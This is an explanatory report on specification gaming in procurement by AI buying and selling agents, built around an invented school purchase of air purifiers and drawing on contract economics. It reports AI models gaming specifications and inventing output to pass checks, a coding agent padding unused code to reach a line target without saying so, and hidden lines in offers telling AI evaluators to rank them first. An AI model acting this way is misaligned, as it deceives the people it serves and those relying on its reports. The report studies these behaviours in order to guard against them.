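# Specification gaming by suppliers when AI agents buy against written requirements

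## How an offer can meet every requirement and still fail the buyer

Most organisations make large purchases against a written specification, a list of requirements that every offer must meet. Suppliers submit offers, and the buyer chooses among those that meet the requirements. This lets suppliers compete on equal terms even if the buyer doesn't know them, and lets the buyer defend its choice afterwards. The weakness is that the requirements only stand in for the purpose of the purchase, which is to meet the buyer's need. Specification gaming happens when a supplier meets the written requirements in a way that defeats that purpose.

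Human buyers have had this problem for as long as they have written specifications. It takes a new form when a buyer hands part of the work to a buying agent, an AI system that reads offers and then chooses, recommends or orders on the buyer's behalf. A buying agent often has little information beyond the specification and the offers. Suppliers can also use AI selling agents to write offers or negotiate for them.

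### From need to payment

A purchase has eight steps, and a buying agent can take part in each. The table illustrates them with an invented school authority that buys air purifiers for its classrooms.

| Step | What happens in the purifier purchase | What a buying agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The authority wants cleaner air during lessons | Question teachers, look up room sizes |
| Written requirement | The authority writes down what every purifier must achieve | Draft the wording |
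| Offers | Suppliers send prices and product data | Find suppliers, invite them, put questions to them |
| Evaluation | The authority checks each offer against the requirements and ranks those that pass | Read, check and rank |
| Award | The authority picks a winner and signs | Recommend a winner, or place the order itself |
| Delivery | The supplier ships the machines | Track the shipment, chase delays |
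| Acceptance | The authority formally decides that the machines meet the contract | Compare delivery papers and test readings with the contract |
| Payment | The authority pays | Release the money |

Buyers differ in how much of the purchasing they delegate to an AI agent. A cautious buyer may let the agent read and rank offers but leave the award to an official. Less cautious buyers may also let it order and pay.

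A mistake also gets harder to fix as the purchase moves along. Before the authority publishes its requirement, it can close a gap by adding a sentence. Once suppliers have answered, closing the gap may mean asking all of them to bid again. After the award, the authority has a contract with one supplier, on wording it wrote itself, and after payment it can no longer use its easiest form of pressure, which is withholding the money. Acceptance checks won't catch the mistake if the agent uses the same wording it used at evaluation, because the same machine will pass again.

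### An invented purchase: 200 air purifiers

The details of the example, including prices and measurements, are also invented. The authority wants one purifier for each of 200 classrooms, and each should clean 300 cubic metres of air an hour during lessons. It writes: "at least 300 m³/h; at most 45 dB; lowest price wins". The 45 dB limit is there so that pupils can hear the teacher.

Four suppliers answer. Offer A costs €180 a unit. At top speed, its machine cleans 320 m³/h and makes 62 dB of noise, about as loud as conversation. At low speed, the noise drops to 44 dB, but the machine cleans only 90 m³/h. The supplier writes only "320 m³/h, 44 dB". Offer B costs €290, and its machine cleans 310 m³/h while making 44 dB of noise. Offers C (€300) and D (€320) would also meet the buyer's needs.

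Both figures in Offer A are true and each meets its requirement, but the authority never required both to hold at the same fan speed. In a lowest-price award, the cheapest offer that meets the requirements wins, so A gets the contract at €36,000 against B's €58,000. Once term starts, a teacher who has to talk over 62 dB turns the machine down. The room then gets 90 m³/h, less than a third of what the authority wanted, and nobody there can see the shortfall.

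Each of these machines cleans 90 m³/h at low speed, so a classroom that needs 300 m³/h would need four of them. Four cost €720, while a single unit of B costs €290. For 200 rooms, the total is €144,000, compared with €58,000 for B.

Even this comparison makes A look better than it is, because noise adds up. Four equal sources together are about 6 dB louder than one (10 × log₁₀ 4), so four machines at 44 dB give roughly 50 dB. That exceeds the 45 dB limit if the limit applied to the room rather than to each machine, which the authority also did not specify. If it noticed the problem only after paying, its cheapest remedy would be to write off the €180 and buy B as well, at €470 a room.

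### Gaming, false claims and persuasion

Offers A and B both show literal compliance, meaning that their statements are true and meet every requirement as worded. Offer A is also a case of gaming because it relies on a gap in the requirements to comply and leaves the buyer's need unmet.

An offer can also fail the buyer because it is false. Suppose a fifth supplier's machine never drops below 50 dB, but the supplier writes "320 m³/h, 44 dB". Or suppose the supplier never measured the noise and wrote a number that looked competitive. That claim is unsupported, meaning the supplier has given no valid evidence for it, though it might turn out to be right. Selling agents can inflate such claims without anyone telling them to.

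Suppliers can also include text meant to sway the evaluator. A crude method is to hide a line in the document that instructs any AI system reading it to rank the offer first. More respectable methods are close to ordinary marketing. Walmart (2025), setting out its plans for shopping by AI agents, expected to need advertising strategies tailored to agents and "agent-specific SEO" (search engine optimisation, or writing web pages so that search engines rank them highly). The retailer reasoned that agents may respond less than people do to images meant to stir emotion, so sellers need other ways to reach them. This isn't dishonest, but it means sellers will write for machine readers, and it is hard to say at what point good presentation becomes manipulation.

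This report is about specification gaming, but the other two matter because an agent that reads only the offer cannot tell the three apart. The line "320 m³/h, 44 dB" is identical whether it comes from the supplier of A, a liar, someone who guessed, or the maker of an excellent machine. An agent may well spot a blatant instruction addressed to it, but a phrase such as "quiet operation at classroom capacity" is harder to judge because it could be information, a falsehood or bait.

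The difference matters because the remedies differ. A buyer can use a laboratory report to show that a supplier lied and so broke a promise. Laboratory reports would not expose a problem with Offer A, because separate certificates for 320 m³/h and 44 dB would both be genuine. An agent that has learned to demand proof for every claim will be safer against fraud but will still buy A.

### Letter and spirit

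*Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) distinguishes perfunctory performance, which stays within the letter of a contract, from consummate performance, which stays within its spirit. The terms come from the economist Oliver Williamson. A's supplier delivers the first without the second. In the paper's model, a court can enforce only perfunctory performance. For example, a judge can establish whether a wedding caterer provided food, but not how good the cake was.

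The next part of the model concerns when a party will do more than the contract strictly requires. Buyer and seller sign a contract early, while the market is competitive, and trade later, when each has few alternatives. Each feels entitled to the best outcome that the contract allows. A party that falls short of that outcome by some amount *a* feels aggrieved and retaliates by "shading", which means withholding consummate performance. For example, a caterer who feels cheated on price skimps on the ingredients or works strictly to rule. Shading inflicts a loss of θ*a* on the other side, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and represents both the wish and the ability to retaliate. The buyer's final payoff is therefore what it got from the trade minus θ times the seller's grievance.

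Hart and Moore's vocabulary fits the purifiers well, but their mechanism does not. They assume that meeting the spirit of a contract costs a seller no more than meeting the letter, so a seller stops at the letter only out of hurt feelings. A's supplier has no grievance, but it does have a cheap machine that can win under the requirement as written.

*Bounded Rationality and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2007) is the better source for the profit-driven case. In one reading of its model, a contract describes a course of action, and the seller finds a way to meet the same requirement that is cheaper for her and less attractive to the buyer. If she saves less than the buyer loses, both can gain by renegotiating, and the buyer ends up paying her to return to the spirit of the deal. How much he pays depends on her bargaining power.

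The school authority is slightly better off than Tirole's buyer because it can go to B, while Tirole's buyer needs the original seller's help to fix the problem. But the authority is worse off on price. Tirole's buyer knows the contract may be flawed and pays less for it from the start, whereas an agent that ranks passing offers by price makes no such deduction.

Offer A also differs from the wedding cake in that its quality can be measured. No court can measure whether a cake was good enough, but anyone with a flow meter and a sound meter can establish what A's machine cleans at 44 dB. The authority missed out on that quality only because nobody had asked for it, so a better-written requirement could have secured it. Better wording will not prevent gaming that relies on quality a buyer cannot observe before award or prove to a court afterwards.

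### Where the term comes from

In machine learning, "specification gaming" describes a type of behaviour by AI systems. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind, defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its examples come mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it kept circling the same few blocks instead of finishing the race.

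The flipped block and Offer A both satisfy a requirement for a measurable feature that usually accompanies the goal, but neither achieves the goal. Krakovna and colleagues caution that they know of no objective way to distinguish gaming from a welcome surprise, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled human experts and proved pivotal in the game. The same difficulty arises in purchasing, because buyers want welcome surprises too. Competition is meant to encourage suppliers to find, say, an odd, cheap device for cleaning classroom air that nobody had thought of, and an agent that rejected every unusual offer would lose that benefit. The only test is whether the offer serves the buyer's purpose, so the agent has to know what that purpose is.

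Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, tied this problem to the economics of contracts. Real contracts never specify what each side gets for every action in every possible situation, because people cannot foresee everything and drafting costs money. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the reward a designer gives an AI system is also an incomplete contract. They call mistakes in it "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

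"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" uses a borrowed example to explain why human contracts mostly work despite their gaps. A robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase that someone has put in its path. A human worker on the same terms walks round the vase, though the contract does not mention vases, because she knows she might have to pay for the breakage, lose the job, get a bad name or feel ashamed. Law and custom supply the missing terms, and she reads them into the contract without being told.

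Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not discuss tenders, but their account suggests why A's supplier does not respect an unwritten term, as the worker does by walking round the vase. Most of the pressures on the worker depend on somebody noticing the broken vase and minding. Air that is two-thirds uncleaned leaves no visible sign. A buying agent that compares offers with a specification, places the order and closes the file does not notice the problem either, and a supplier that expects such a buyer has less reason to respect terms that nobody wrote down.

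Unlike the robot in the machine learning example, which games the people it works for, a supplier games the other party to a deal, and may do so deliberately for its own benefit.

Selling agents are AI systems with a target to hit, so both senses of specification gaming apply to them. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested a range of language models in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one setting, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can meet its quota only by including invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale. Every frontier model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed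 between 32% and 170% more often than the version before that training. Telling a model not to exploit particular features of its task substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

Most of these models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, and no model writes an offer in any of the eight settings. Still, if a supplier tells its selling agent to win the tender, the agent could well come up with Offer A without the supplier having thought of it.

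### How far agents were buying by late 2026

By the end of 2026 an AI agent could complete a consumer purchase, including payment, but very few people let it. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that the payment company Stripe counted $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier. Stripe's head of economic research said the technology was three months old and that consumers who used it seemed to come back.

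PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes how retailers were meanwhile deciding whether to admit agents, and on what terms. Walmart announced a separate access point for agents, called Agent Gateway, on 21 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reports that it was to open as a trial for companies and developers, with controls over what agents can buy and see.

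Purchasing by firms is closer to the school authority's case, but the evidence on it is weaker. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reported in July that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals, and that companies were still working out how much authority to give them. This trade press account supports the claim that automated supplier negotiation happens, but it is little evidence of how common it is or how well buyers do from it.

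Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025, and work on the standard has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure sign-in and payment. The protocol lets a person authorise an agent's purchase with a cryptographically signed document called a mandate. If the person is present, they see the finished shopping basket and sign for it. If not, they sign an "open" mandate with conditions in advance. The agent later assembles a basket that fits the conditions and signs a "closed" mandate with its own key. Early versions used an Intent Mandate and a Cart Mandate, but the current one uses a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money.

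Much of what a buyer wants can't be written directly into these documents. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a request for two concert tickets, "close to the main stage", for no more than $1,000. The price limit goes into the Payment Mandate. But the documentation defines only two kinds of condition for the Checkout Mandate: a list of allowed merchants, and a list of acceptable item numbers with quantities. "Close to the main stage" is neither, so the agent has to turn it into item numbers. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the protocol does not cover how an agent works out what the user wants.

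Developers can define further kinds of condition, but each needs an exact checking procedure that runs in deterministic code, without a language model's interpretation. There are good security reasons for this, since AP2 treats the shopping agent itself as a potential attacker. But it means a condition can enforce only what it literally states. The merchant is also responsible for checking that the basket satisfies the buyer's conditions on the goods.

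The protocol has some protection against misunderstandings. The agent must first repeat back to the user what it thinks it should buy, and a merchant that doubts whether it can meet the request can ask the user to confirm. These checks help when someone has doubts, but nobody has doubts about Offer A. Suppose the school authority's agent finds that all four purifiers meet the written requirements, lists their item numbers as acceptable and sets a budget. The authority signs. The agent picks the cheapest, the merchant confirms that the item is on the list and the quantity is 200, and the payment goes through. Every signature is valid, and in a dispute the record would prove that the authority had agreed to buy 200 machines that clean only 90 m³/h when the room is quiet.

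## Writing the requirement and searching it for gaps

A few more words in the requirement would have kept Offer A out. They look obvious now, but the authority would have had to think of them before it saw any offers, and that takes time and expertise. Extra conditions also cost money later, because somebody has to check them and some suppliers will not bid because of them. A buyer therefore has to decide how much detail is worth adding.

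### How much detail pays

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, drew on the private construction industry to model a buyer's choice between paying for a comprehensive design at the start and risking an expensive renegotiation if the design turns out to lack something. The right balance depends partly on how the buyer pays. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier keeps whatever it saves, so it works cheaply, but any change to the design starts an argument about money. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer covers the supplier's costs and adds a fee, which makes changes easier to agree but gives the supplier little reason to economise. Bajari and Tadelis find that cost-plus contracts become the better choice as projects get more complex. The working-paper version, Bajari and Tadelis (2000), *Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, adds that when products are more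 complex, buyers do better to make them in-house.

Air purifiers are a simple, standard product, so a fixed price and a full description make sense. But a fixed price also rewards gaming, since a supplier that delivers a €180 machine instead of a €290 one keeps the difference. Under a cost-plus contract, the supplier would gain little because the saving would go to the buyer.

Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, the later version of the paper that fitted Offer A's profit motive, works out what a gap costs. A buyer and a seller know a standard design. With probability ρ it is wrong for the buyer, and it is then worth Δ less to him than the right design. Before signing, either side can spend effort looking for problems. If one of them finds the right design and mentions it, they write it into the contract. If not, the seller delivers the standard design and the buyer discovers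 the problem in use. The seller can put it right at a cost of *a*, which is less than Δ, so the two have Δ − *a* to gain by renegotiating. The seller takes a share σ of that gain, where σ is her bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1. What she takes is called the hold-up:

*h* = σ(Δ − *a*)

The formula also covers a seller who meets only the letter of a contract. Δ is then the buyer's loss from the cheap performance, and *a* is the saving the seller gives up by performing properly.

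Suppose, in a variation on the invented purchase, that the supplier of a noisy purifier could fit a quieter fan for €40. There is a 20% chance that the requirement has a gap of this kind (ρ = 0.2), the gap would cost the school €200 a machine, and the two sides bargain as equals (σ = 0.5). If the gap exists, fixing it saves €160 after the cost of the fan, and the supplier takes half of that, €80. The authority also covers the €40 for the fan, so it pays €120 to avoid a loss of €200. This raises the price of Offer A from €180 to €300, which is €10 more than Offer B. The expected hold-up is 20% of €80, or €16 a machine. Adding the expected cost of the fan (€8) brings the total to €24 a machine, or €4,800 for 200 machines.

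The €8 is wasted on fitting a second fan, while the €16 only moves from the buyer to the seller. Finding the gap therefore saves society only €8, but the buyer also wants to avoid losing the €16, so it searches harder than the saving to society justifies. This is why Tirole concludes that contracts can be too complete. Raising the chance of finding the gap by one percentage point saves society 8 cents a machine and saves the buyer between 20 and 24 cents. The buyer can save less than the full 24 cents because sellers who expect to profit from gaps charge less at the start, and a buyer who closes the gap gives up that discount. A search that found half of all such gaps would be worth about €2,200 to the authority over 200 machines, enough to pay for a few days of an expert's time or a great deal of an AI agent's.

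Detail is far more expensive on large projects. Tirole cites British figures for contracts in which a private firm builds and then runs a public facility. Negotiating the London Underground deal cost £180 million, excluding the bidders' spending, and outside advisers on health service deals cost about 3.7% of the capital value on average.

Assuming equal bargaining power may overstate the buyer's position. *Identification and Estimation of Auctions with Incomplete Contracts* (An and Tang, 2015) extends the model to auctions and estimates it on highway contracts in California. On average, the winning contractor had significantly more bargaining power than the state, and its power was greater when more firms had taken part in the auction. If the purifier supplier's share of bargaining power were 0.7, the hold-up would rise from €80 to €112. Having many bidders does not protect the buyer from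 hold-up, because it happens after the other bidders have left.

The search also has to happen before signing. If the authority found the gap after signing but before production, it could still avoid the second fan, but the supplier could charge for changing the contract. The authority would then gain only its half of the €40, or €4 a machine in expectation.

### Why suppliers keep quiet

Suppliers often know more about a product than the buyer does, so they are well placed to notice gaps. But in Tirole's model, each side looks mainly for bad news about its own position. The buyer looks for gaps that would let the seller charge him later. The seller looks for terms that might cost her more than she expects, and for benefits of her product that would justify a higher price. If she finds a gap that hurts the buyer, she usually gains by staying silent. In the fan example, if the buyer has not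 searched, she gains €60 a machine, which is the €80 she will collect later minus the €20 by which the buyer's suspicion has already lowered the price.

A seller without rivals has little reason to look for gaps in the requirement, since she will profit from them anyway when they surface. In a competitive tender, sellers lower their bids by the amount they expect to earn from gaps, so the winner loses money if the contract has none. Sellers therefore want to know before they bid whether the requirement has gaps.

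*Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Herweg and Schmidt, 2018) models an auction in which sellers compete to supply the same design, and the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. A seller that tells the buyer about a flaw gains nothing, because the buyer corrects the design for every bidder. A seller that says nothing can bid its cost minus the profit it expects from renegotiation, which in the fan example means bidding €80 below cost.

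The buyer can lose in several ways. If the silent seller wins, the parties fix the flaw late and pay the extra €40. The silent seller can also beat a rival that would have made the product for up to €80 less. If the silent seller loses, nobody mentions the flaw, and the buyer bears the whole €200.

Herweg and Schmidt call the evidence that contractors hide flaws they know about "mostly anecdotal", because for legal reasons no contractor will admit to doing so. They point to the Big Dig, a highway project in Boston, where more than 3,200 design flaws led to renegotiation and $1.1 billion of unplanned cost. For one set of tunnels, the engineers expected to pay about $260 million, the lowest bid was $218 million, and the contract then grew by $128 million. The model predicts this pattern, but it would look the same if the winner had bid low in good faith. Representatives of construction companies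 gave more direct testimony at a workshop, where they told Schmidt that flaws were the only thing that interested them in a public project, since competition left no profit in the rest.

They propose improving the design separately from choosing the supplier. The buyer publishes a draft design, and each seller sends any flaws it has found to an independent arbitrator in a sealed envelope. The arbitrator checks each flaw and estimates what it would have cost. If only one seller reports a flaw, that seller receives what it would have earned by staying silent and winning the contract, which is €80 in the example. If two sellers report the same flaw, neither gets anything for it. The buyer then corrects the design and holds an ordinary auction. Sellers have no reason to hide a flaw, because silence would earn them the €80 only if they won the contract and nobody else had reported it.

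The arbitrator needs to recognise a flaw when a seller points it out, but does not need to know in advance what flaws might exist. The buyer also needs some idea of its own bargaining power to set the reward, which has to be larger if sellers must spend money to find flaws.

The scheme fits Offer A less well. In the model, every seller would deliver the same design and would profit from a flaw by charging to fix it. A's supplier profits by winning with a machine that a corrected requirement would exclude. It would lose the sale by reporting the gap, so €80 might not be enough to persuade it. The suppliers of B, C and D lose the contract because of the gap, so they would probably report it without payment if anyone asked.

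A plain lowest-price tender rarely gives them the chance. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, studied private building contracts in Northern California and concluded that auctions may stifle communication and so prevent the buyer from using the contractor's expertise to design the project. The authority could avoid this by publishing a draft requirement and inviting comments before it asks for prices. It should read those comments carefully, because D's supplier may well propose a condition that only D's machine can meet.

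### How buyers learn of gaps and forget them

California once required motorcyclists to "wear helmets", and riders complied by strapping them to their arms. The state then rewrote the law to require a helmet of the right size, fastened on the rider's head with its straps. *Loopholes* (Jehiel and Newman, 2009) also describes a company that paid its typists by the keystroke. One typist earned far more than the rest by eating lunch at her desk with one hand and hitting the nearest key with the other, so the company went back to fixed wages. Jehiel and Newman ask why people who write rules keep making such mistakes when so many others have made them before.

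They answer with a model in which each generation of buyers (or employers) learns by watching the one before. A newcomer observes *k* existing contracts and then writes one. If it has seen anybody cheat, it writes a tight contract that prevents cheating but costs more. If it has seen no cheating, it decides that cheating is probably impossible and writes a loose one. But because tight contracts prevent cheating, newcomers who see only tight contracts find no sign that anybody would cheat without them.

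Suppose cheating is in fact possible, and a share *x* of contracts is loose. The chance that a newcomer sees no loose contract among the *k* it observes is (1 − *x*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and this is the share of loose contracts in the next generation. The share stays constant when *x* = (1 − *x*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If newcomers observe one contract each, this constant share is half of all contracts. It is 38% with two observations and still about one in six with ten.

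The market settles at these levels only if newcomers also look at earlier generations. If they look only at the current one, the market alternates between periods when everybody writes loose contracts and periods when everybody writes tight ones. When there are several ways to cheat, a contract can gain a clause for each exploit discovered, until someone who has never seen cheating goes back to the simple version. Jehiel and Newman also describe the opposite failure, which they call bureaucratic. If newcomers are suspicious from the start, everybody pays for clauses against things that cannot happen, and nobody learns that the clauses are unnecessary.

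Expert drafters also leave loopholes. In 2016, the clothing company J. Crew used a loophole in a complex debt contract to move $250 million of collateral out of its lenders' reach. In *Loopholes in Complex Contracts*, Badawi simulates drafting in which new contracts combine terms from earlier ones that performed well, and finds that this kind of learning produces loopholes as a by-product.

A buyer should keep a record of why each clause exists. An agent that can read every past contract and every complaint about one has, in effect, a very large *k* and a long memory. But it can learn only from exploits that somebody noticed, and nobody may ever notice Offer A's.

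### AI makes the search cheap for suppliers too

Meeting a requirement without serving its purpose now takes little effort, as a university course in Latin America showed. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) describes an assignment that gave 18 pairs of students one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with AI coding agents. Only three pairs reached the target, and all three did so with generated code that their application never used. In one project, only 742 of the 137,733 lines belonged to the real program. Another team added 13,000 automated tests that tested no part of the application.

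In the 742-line project, a student told the agent that the team needed 100,000 lines and asked what to do. The agent suggested generating code automatically, wrote a script for it and enlarged the output when asked, without mentioning that the program would never use any of it. In another project, the agent did warn that such padding would be "artificial inflation", but the student added it the next day anyway. Pinto and colleagues conclude that agents did not create the incentive to game the target but reduced the effort required to writing a prompt.

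Another team told its agent to reach the required size only by making the application do more. The team finished with 79,741 lines and missed the target. A buyer applying the requirement as written would have rejected this team and accepted the one whose working program was 742 lines long.

These were students working for a grade, and the audit confirmed no padding in the other 15 projects, so the study is weak evidence of how many firms would pad their work. It is better evidence that the effort of padding no longer deters anyone. The instructors could have found the gap themselves by asking an agent for the least work that would pass. They now suggest measuring scope instead, for example by counting the features that demonstrably work.

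Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that agents can also look for gaps without being asked. In one setting, a model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The model knew that a script would check only whether each answer existed and had the right format. In one run, the model read the script and then invented a summary of an article it had never seen. A selling agent that knows how the buyer will screen offers is in a similar position.

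After reasoning training, gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Selling purifiers is more like the non-coding settings, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide. One countermeasure was to tell models that they could skip an impossible task, which cut gaming in the empty-file setting to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. A buyer can similarly let suppliers answer "we cannot meet this, but here is the nearest product we have", so that an honest answer does not end the conversation. Another countermeasure was to forbid the exact exploit, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that people would rarely know every possible exploit in real use. A buyer has the same problem if it adds clauses only against tricks it has already seen.

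### Searching for the cheapest product that would pass

A buyer can search the requirements for gaps before suppliers do, while fixing one still takes only a sentence. The buyer starts by writing the purpose beside each requirement. Beside "at most 45 dB", the authority would write, "pupils can hear the teacher while the machine cleans at the full rate". Writing this down is enough to reveal the gap that Offer A used. The note also gives later officials who have never had a noisy purifier a reason to keep the condition.

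The buyer then chooses what kind of requirement to write. A design requirement specifies what to build, such as a filter of a certain grade, while a performance requirement specifies what the product must achieve. Design requirements are easier to check, but if the design is wrong, the supplier can follow it exactly and still deliver a useless product. Herweg and Schmidt describe plans for Berlin's new airport in which several escalators were two feet too short. The builder pointed this out after winning the contract and asked for a large price increase. The airport company refused, so the builder followed the plans, and the escalators needed a three-step staircase to reach the floor.

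A performance requirement leaves such decisions to the supplier, who may find a good solution the buyer hadn't thought of. It is the better choice for the purifiers, since the authority cares about clean air and has no preference about fans. But "at least 300 m³/h" was also a performance requirement, and it failed because a performance figure means little without the conditions under which the product achieves it. The buyer therefore has to state which values must hold at the same time, as California did when it required the helmet to be on the head, fastened and the right size.

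The authority gives the agent the requirement without its purpose and asks for the cheapest product, real or imaginable, that would meet every line. It withholds the purpose because an agent that knows what the buyer wants may read that into the wording and miss unsuitable products that the wording allows. A second agent or an official then compares the product with the purpose. If the product would not meet the school's needs, the authority revises the wording and asks again.

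The table shows how this might go for the purifiers. The products and prices are invented, like the rest of the purchase.

| Round | Requirement as it stands | Cheapest product that passes | What the school would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 300 m³/h; at most 45 dB | €180: meets one figure at high speed and the other at low speed | 90 m³/h during lessons |
| 2 | Both figures must hold at one fan setting, with noise measured one metre away | €210: a quiet fan with a coarse filter | 300 m³/h of moving air, with the fine particles still in it |
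| 3 | The 300 m³/h must be air cleaned of fine particles | €240: a fine filter that clogs within weeks | Clean air until half-term |
| 4 | Both figures must still hold after 1,200 hours on one filter, about a school year of lessons | €260: the same machine, after 1,200 hours in a dust-free room | Clean air until half-term |
| 5 | The 1,200 hours must be in ordinary classroom air | €290: Offer B | What it needs |

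The authority can stop when the cheapest product that passes is one it would be content to own. The prices also show how much each gap is worth to a supplier. In round 1, a machine that passes costs €110 less than one that serves the purpose, which is €22,000 over 200 classrooms. By round 4, the difference is €30, and by round 5 it has gone. The finished requirement reads:

> At a single fan setting, each purifier must remove fine particles from at least 300 m³/h of air while making at most 45 dB, measured one metre away. It must still do so after 1,200 hours in ordinary classroom air on the same filter.

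None of the models or studies above tests this procedure, and a search that finds no gaps does not prove the requirement is sound. The agent may propose machines that nobody could build, or overlook something any teacher would know, such as that pupils near a draughty machine will switch it off. It makes sense to repeat the search with a different model, since suppliers will not all use the same one, and to show the results to someone who works in a classroom.

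### When more detail costs too much

AI makes it easier to find gaps and draft repairs, but it doesn't reduce the burden of the finished conditions. Someone has to check each one, even if it guards against something no supplier would ever do. A condition can also open a new gap. The filter condition in the table gave suppliers their first reason to run a machine for 1,200 hours in a dust-free room.

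Each condition may also drive suppliers away. Suppose the authority suspects one more gap like the one in the fan example, with an expected cost of €4,800, and can close it only with a condition that D's machine alone would meet. It would then pay €320 a machine instead of €290, or €6,000 more in total, so it would do better to accept the risk. The extra cost could be higher still, because D's supplier might raise its price once it has no competition. In the Californian highway auctions, An and Tang found that mark-ups rose sharply as the number of bidders fell.

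## Choosing the award rule: what the lowest price selects

A buyer with a sound requirement is right to want many bidders. The OECD advised public buyers in October 2026 to look closely at contracts that attract only one bid, as Nordqvist reports in *Fewer bidders can make public contracts harder for businesses and taxpayers* (2026). But if the requirement still has a gap, every extra bidder is one more firm that may find it. In a lowest-price award, that firm will usually win, because the easiest way to offer the lowest price is to leave out the expensive part of the product.

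### More bidders, more risk

Suppose each bidder independently has a 10% chance of offering an empty machine, one that is cheap and meets every requirement but not the buyer's need. Suppose also that such an offer always wins. With *n* bidders, the chance that nobody offers one is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that an empty machine wins is 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 27% with three bidders and 65% with ten.

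More bidders also bring lower prices, which must be weighed against the greater chance that an empty machine wins. Suppose every supplier could sell the school authority a good purifier at a price between €280 and €340, with all prices in that range equally likely. The cheapest good machine then costs €295 on average with three suppliers and about €285 with ten. If an empty machine wins at €180, the authority writes it off and buys the cheapest good one as well. Its expected cost per classroom is €344 with three bidders and €403 with ten. Going from three bidders to ten saves about €10 on the good machine but adds €68 in expected write-offs.

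These results depend on the buyer missing every empty offer. If its agent caught nine in ten, the chance that an empty machine wins would drop to 3% with three bidders and 10% with ten, and the expected costs would be nearly equal, at €300 and €303. With a slightly better check, ten bidders would be cheaper than three.

The bidders may not be independent either. If they all use the same AI model to read the requirement, they may all find the gap or all miss it, and in the extreme case the risk stays at 10% however many bid. On the other hand, the 10% may grow with the number of bidders, because a supplier of good machines that keeps losing to suppliers of empty ones has to copy them or stop bidding.

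### Why the cheapest seller may be the worst

Adverse selection occurs when the terms of a deal attract the partners one least wants. Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, studied it in purchasing where each seller knows the quality of its own product and the buyer does not. If better products cost more to make, the seller who can bid lowest tends to have the worst one. They found that auctions are frequently inefficient in such cases, and that the buyer often does better to make suppliers take-it-or-leave-it offers one at a time, in a set order. The working-paper version, Manelli and Vincent (1992), *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, described the auction as optimal in "only a small class of environments".

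Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, restates the conditions for sellers who all look alike to the buyer. Let *q* be a seller's cost, which also stands for its quality, and let *v*(*q*) be what the product is worth to the buyer. *F*(*q*) is the probability that a seller's cost is at most *q*, and *f*(*q*) is the density of costs at that point. What the buyer gains from a seller of quality *q* is:

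*g*(*q*) = *v*(*q*) − *q* − *F*(*q*)/*f*(*q*)

The last term is there because sellers can lie about their costs. A buyer who will pay enough for an expensive product also pays more to sellers of cheap ones, who can pretend that theirs are expensive. If costs are spread evenly from zero upwards, this term equals *q*, and the formula becomes *v*(*q*) − 2*q*. An extra euro of production cost is then worth paying for only if it brings the buyer more than two euros of value.

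If *g* falls as quality rises, better products aren't worth what they cost the buyer, and an ordinary auction with a maximum price is best. If *g* rises throughout, the buyer would like to favour the better sellers but can't, because sellers of cheap products would claim high costs, so its best option is to ignore price and choose at random. Sequential offers can have the same effect. The buyer offers a price that would cover even the best product to the first supplier on a list whose order is unrelated to costs, and the supplier accepts.

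This theory concerns unverifiable quality, which the buyer cannot observe before award or prove to a court afterwards, so it does not apply to Offer A's measurable defect. It matters for whatever the buyer still cannot check after improving the requirement, such as how a machine will hold up in its sixth year.

### Price floors and forbidden bids

Some rules fall between an auction and a lottery, limiting price competition only where it does harm. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2022), in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, propose one they call a lowball lottery auction. The buyer announces a floor and a ceiling for bids. The lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. If several sellers bid the floor, the buyer draws lots among them and pays the winner the floor price.

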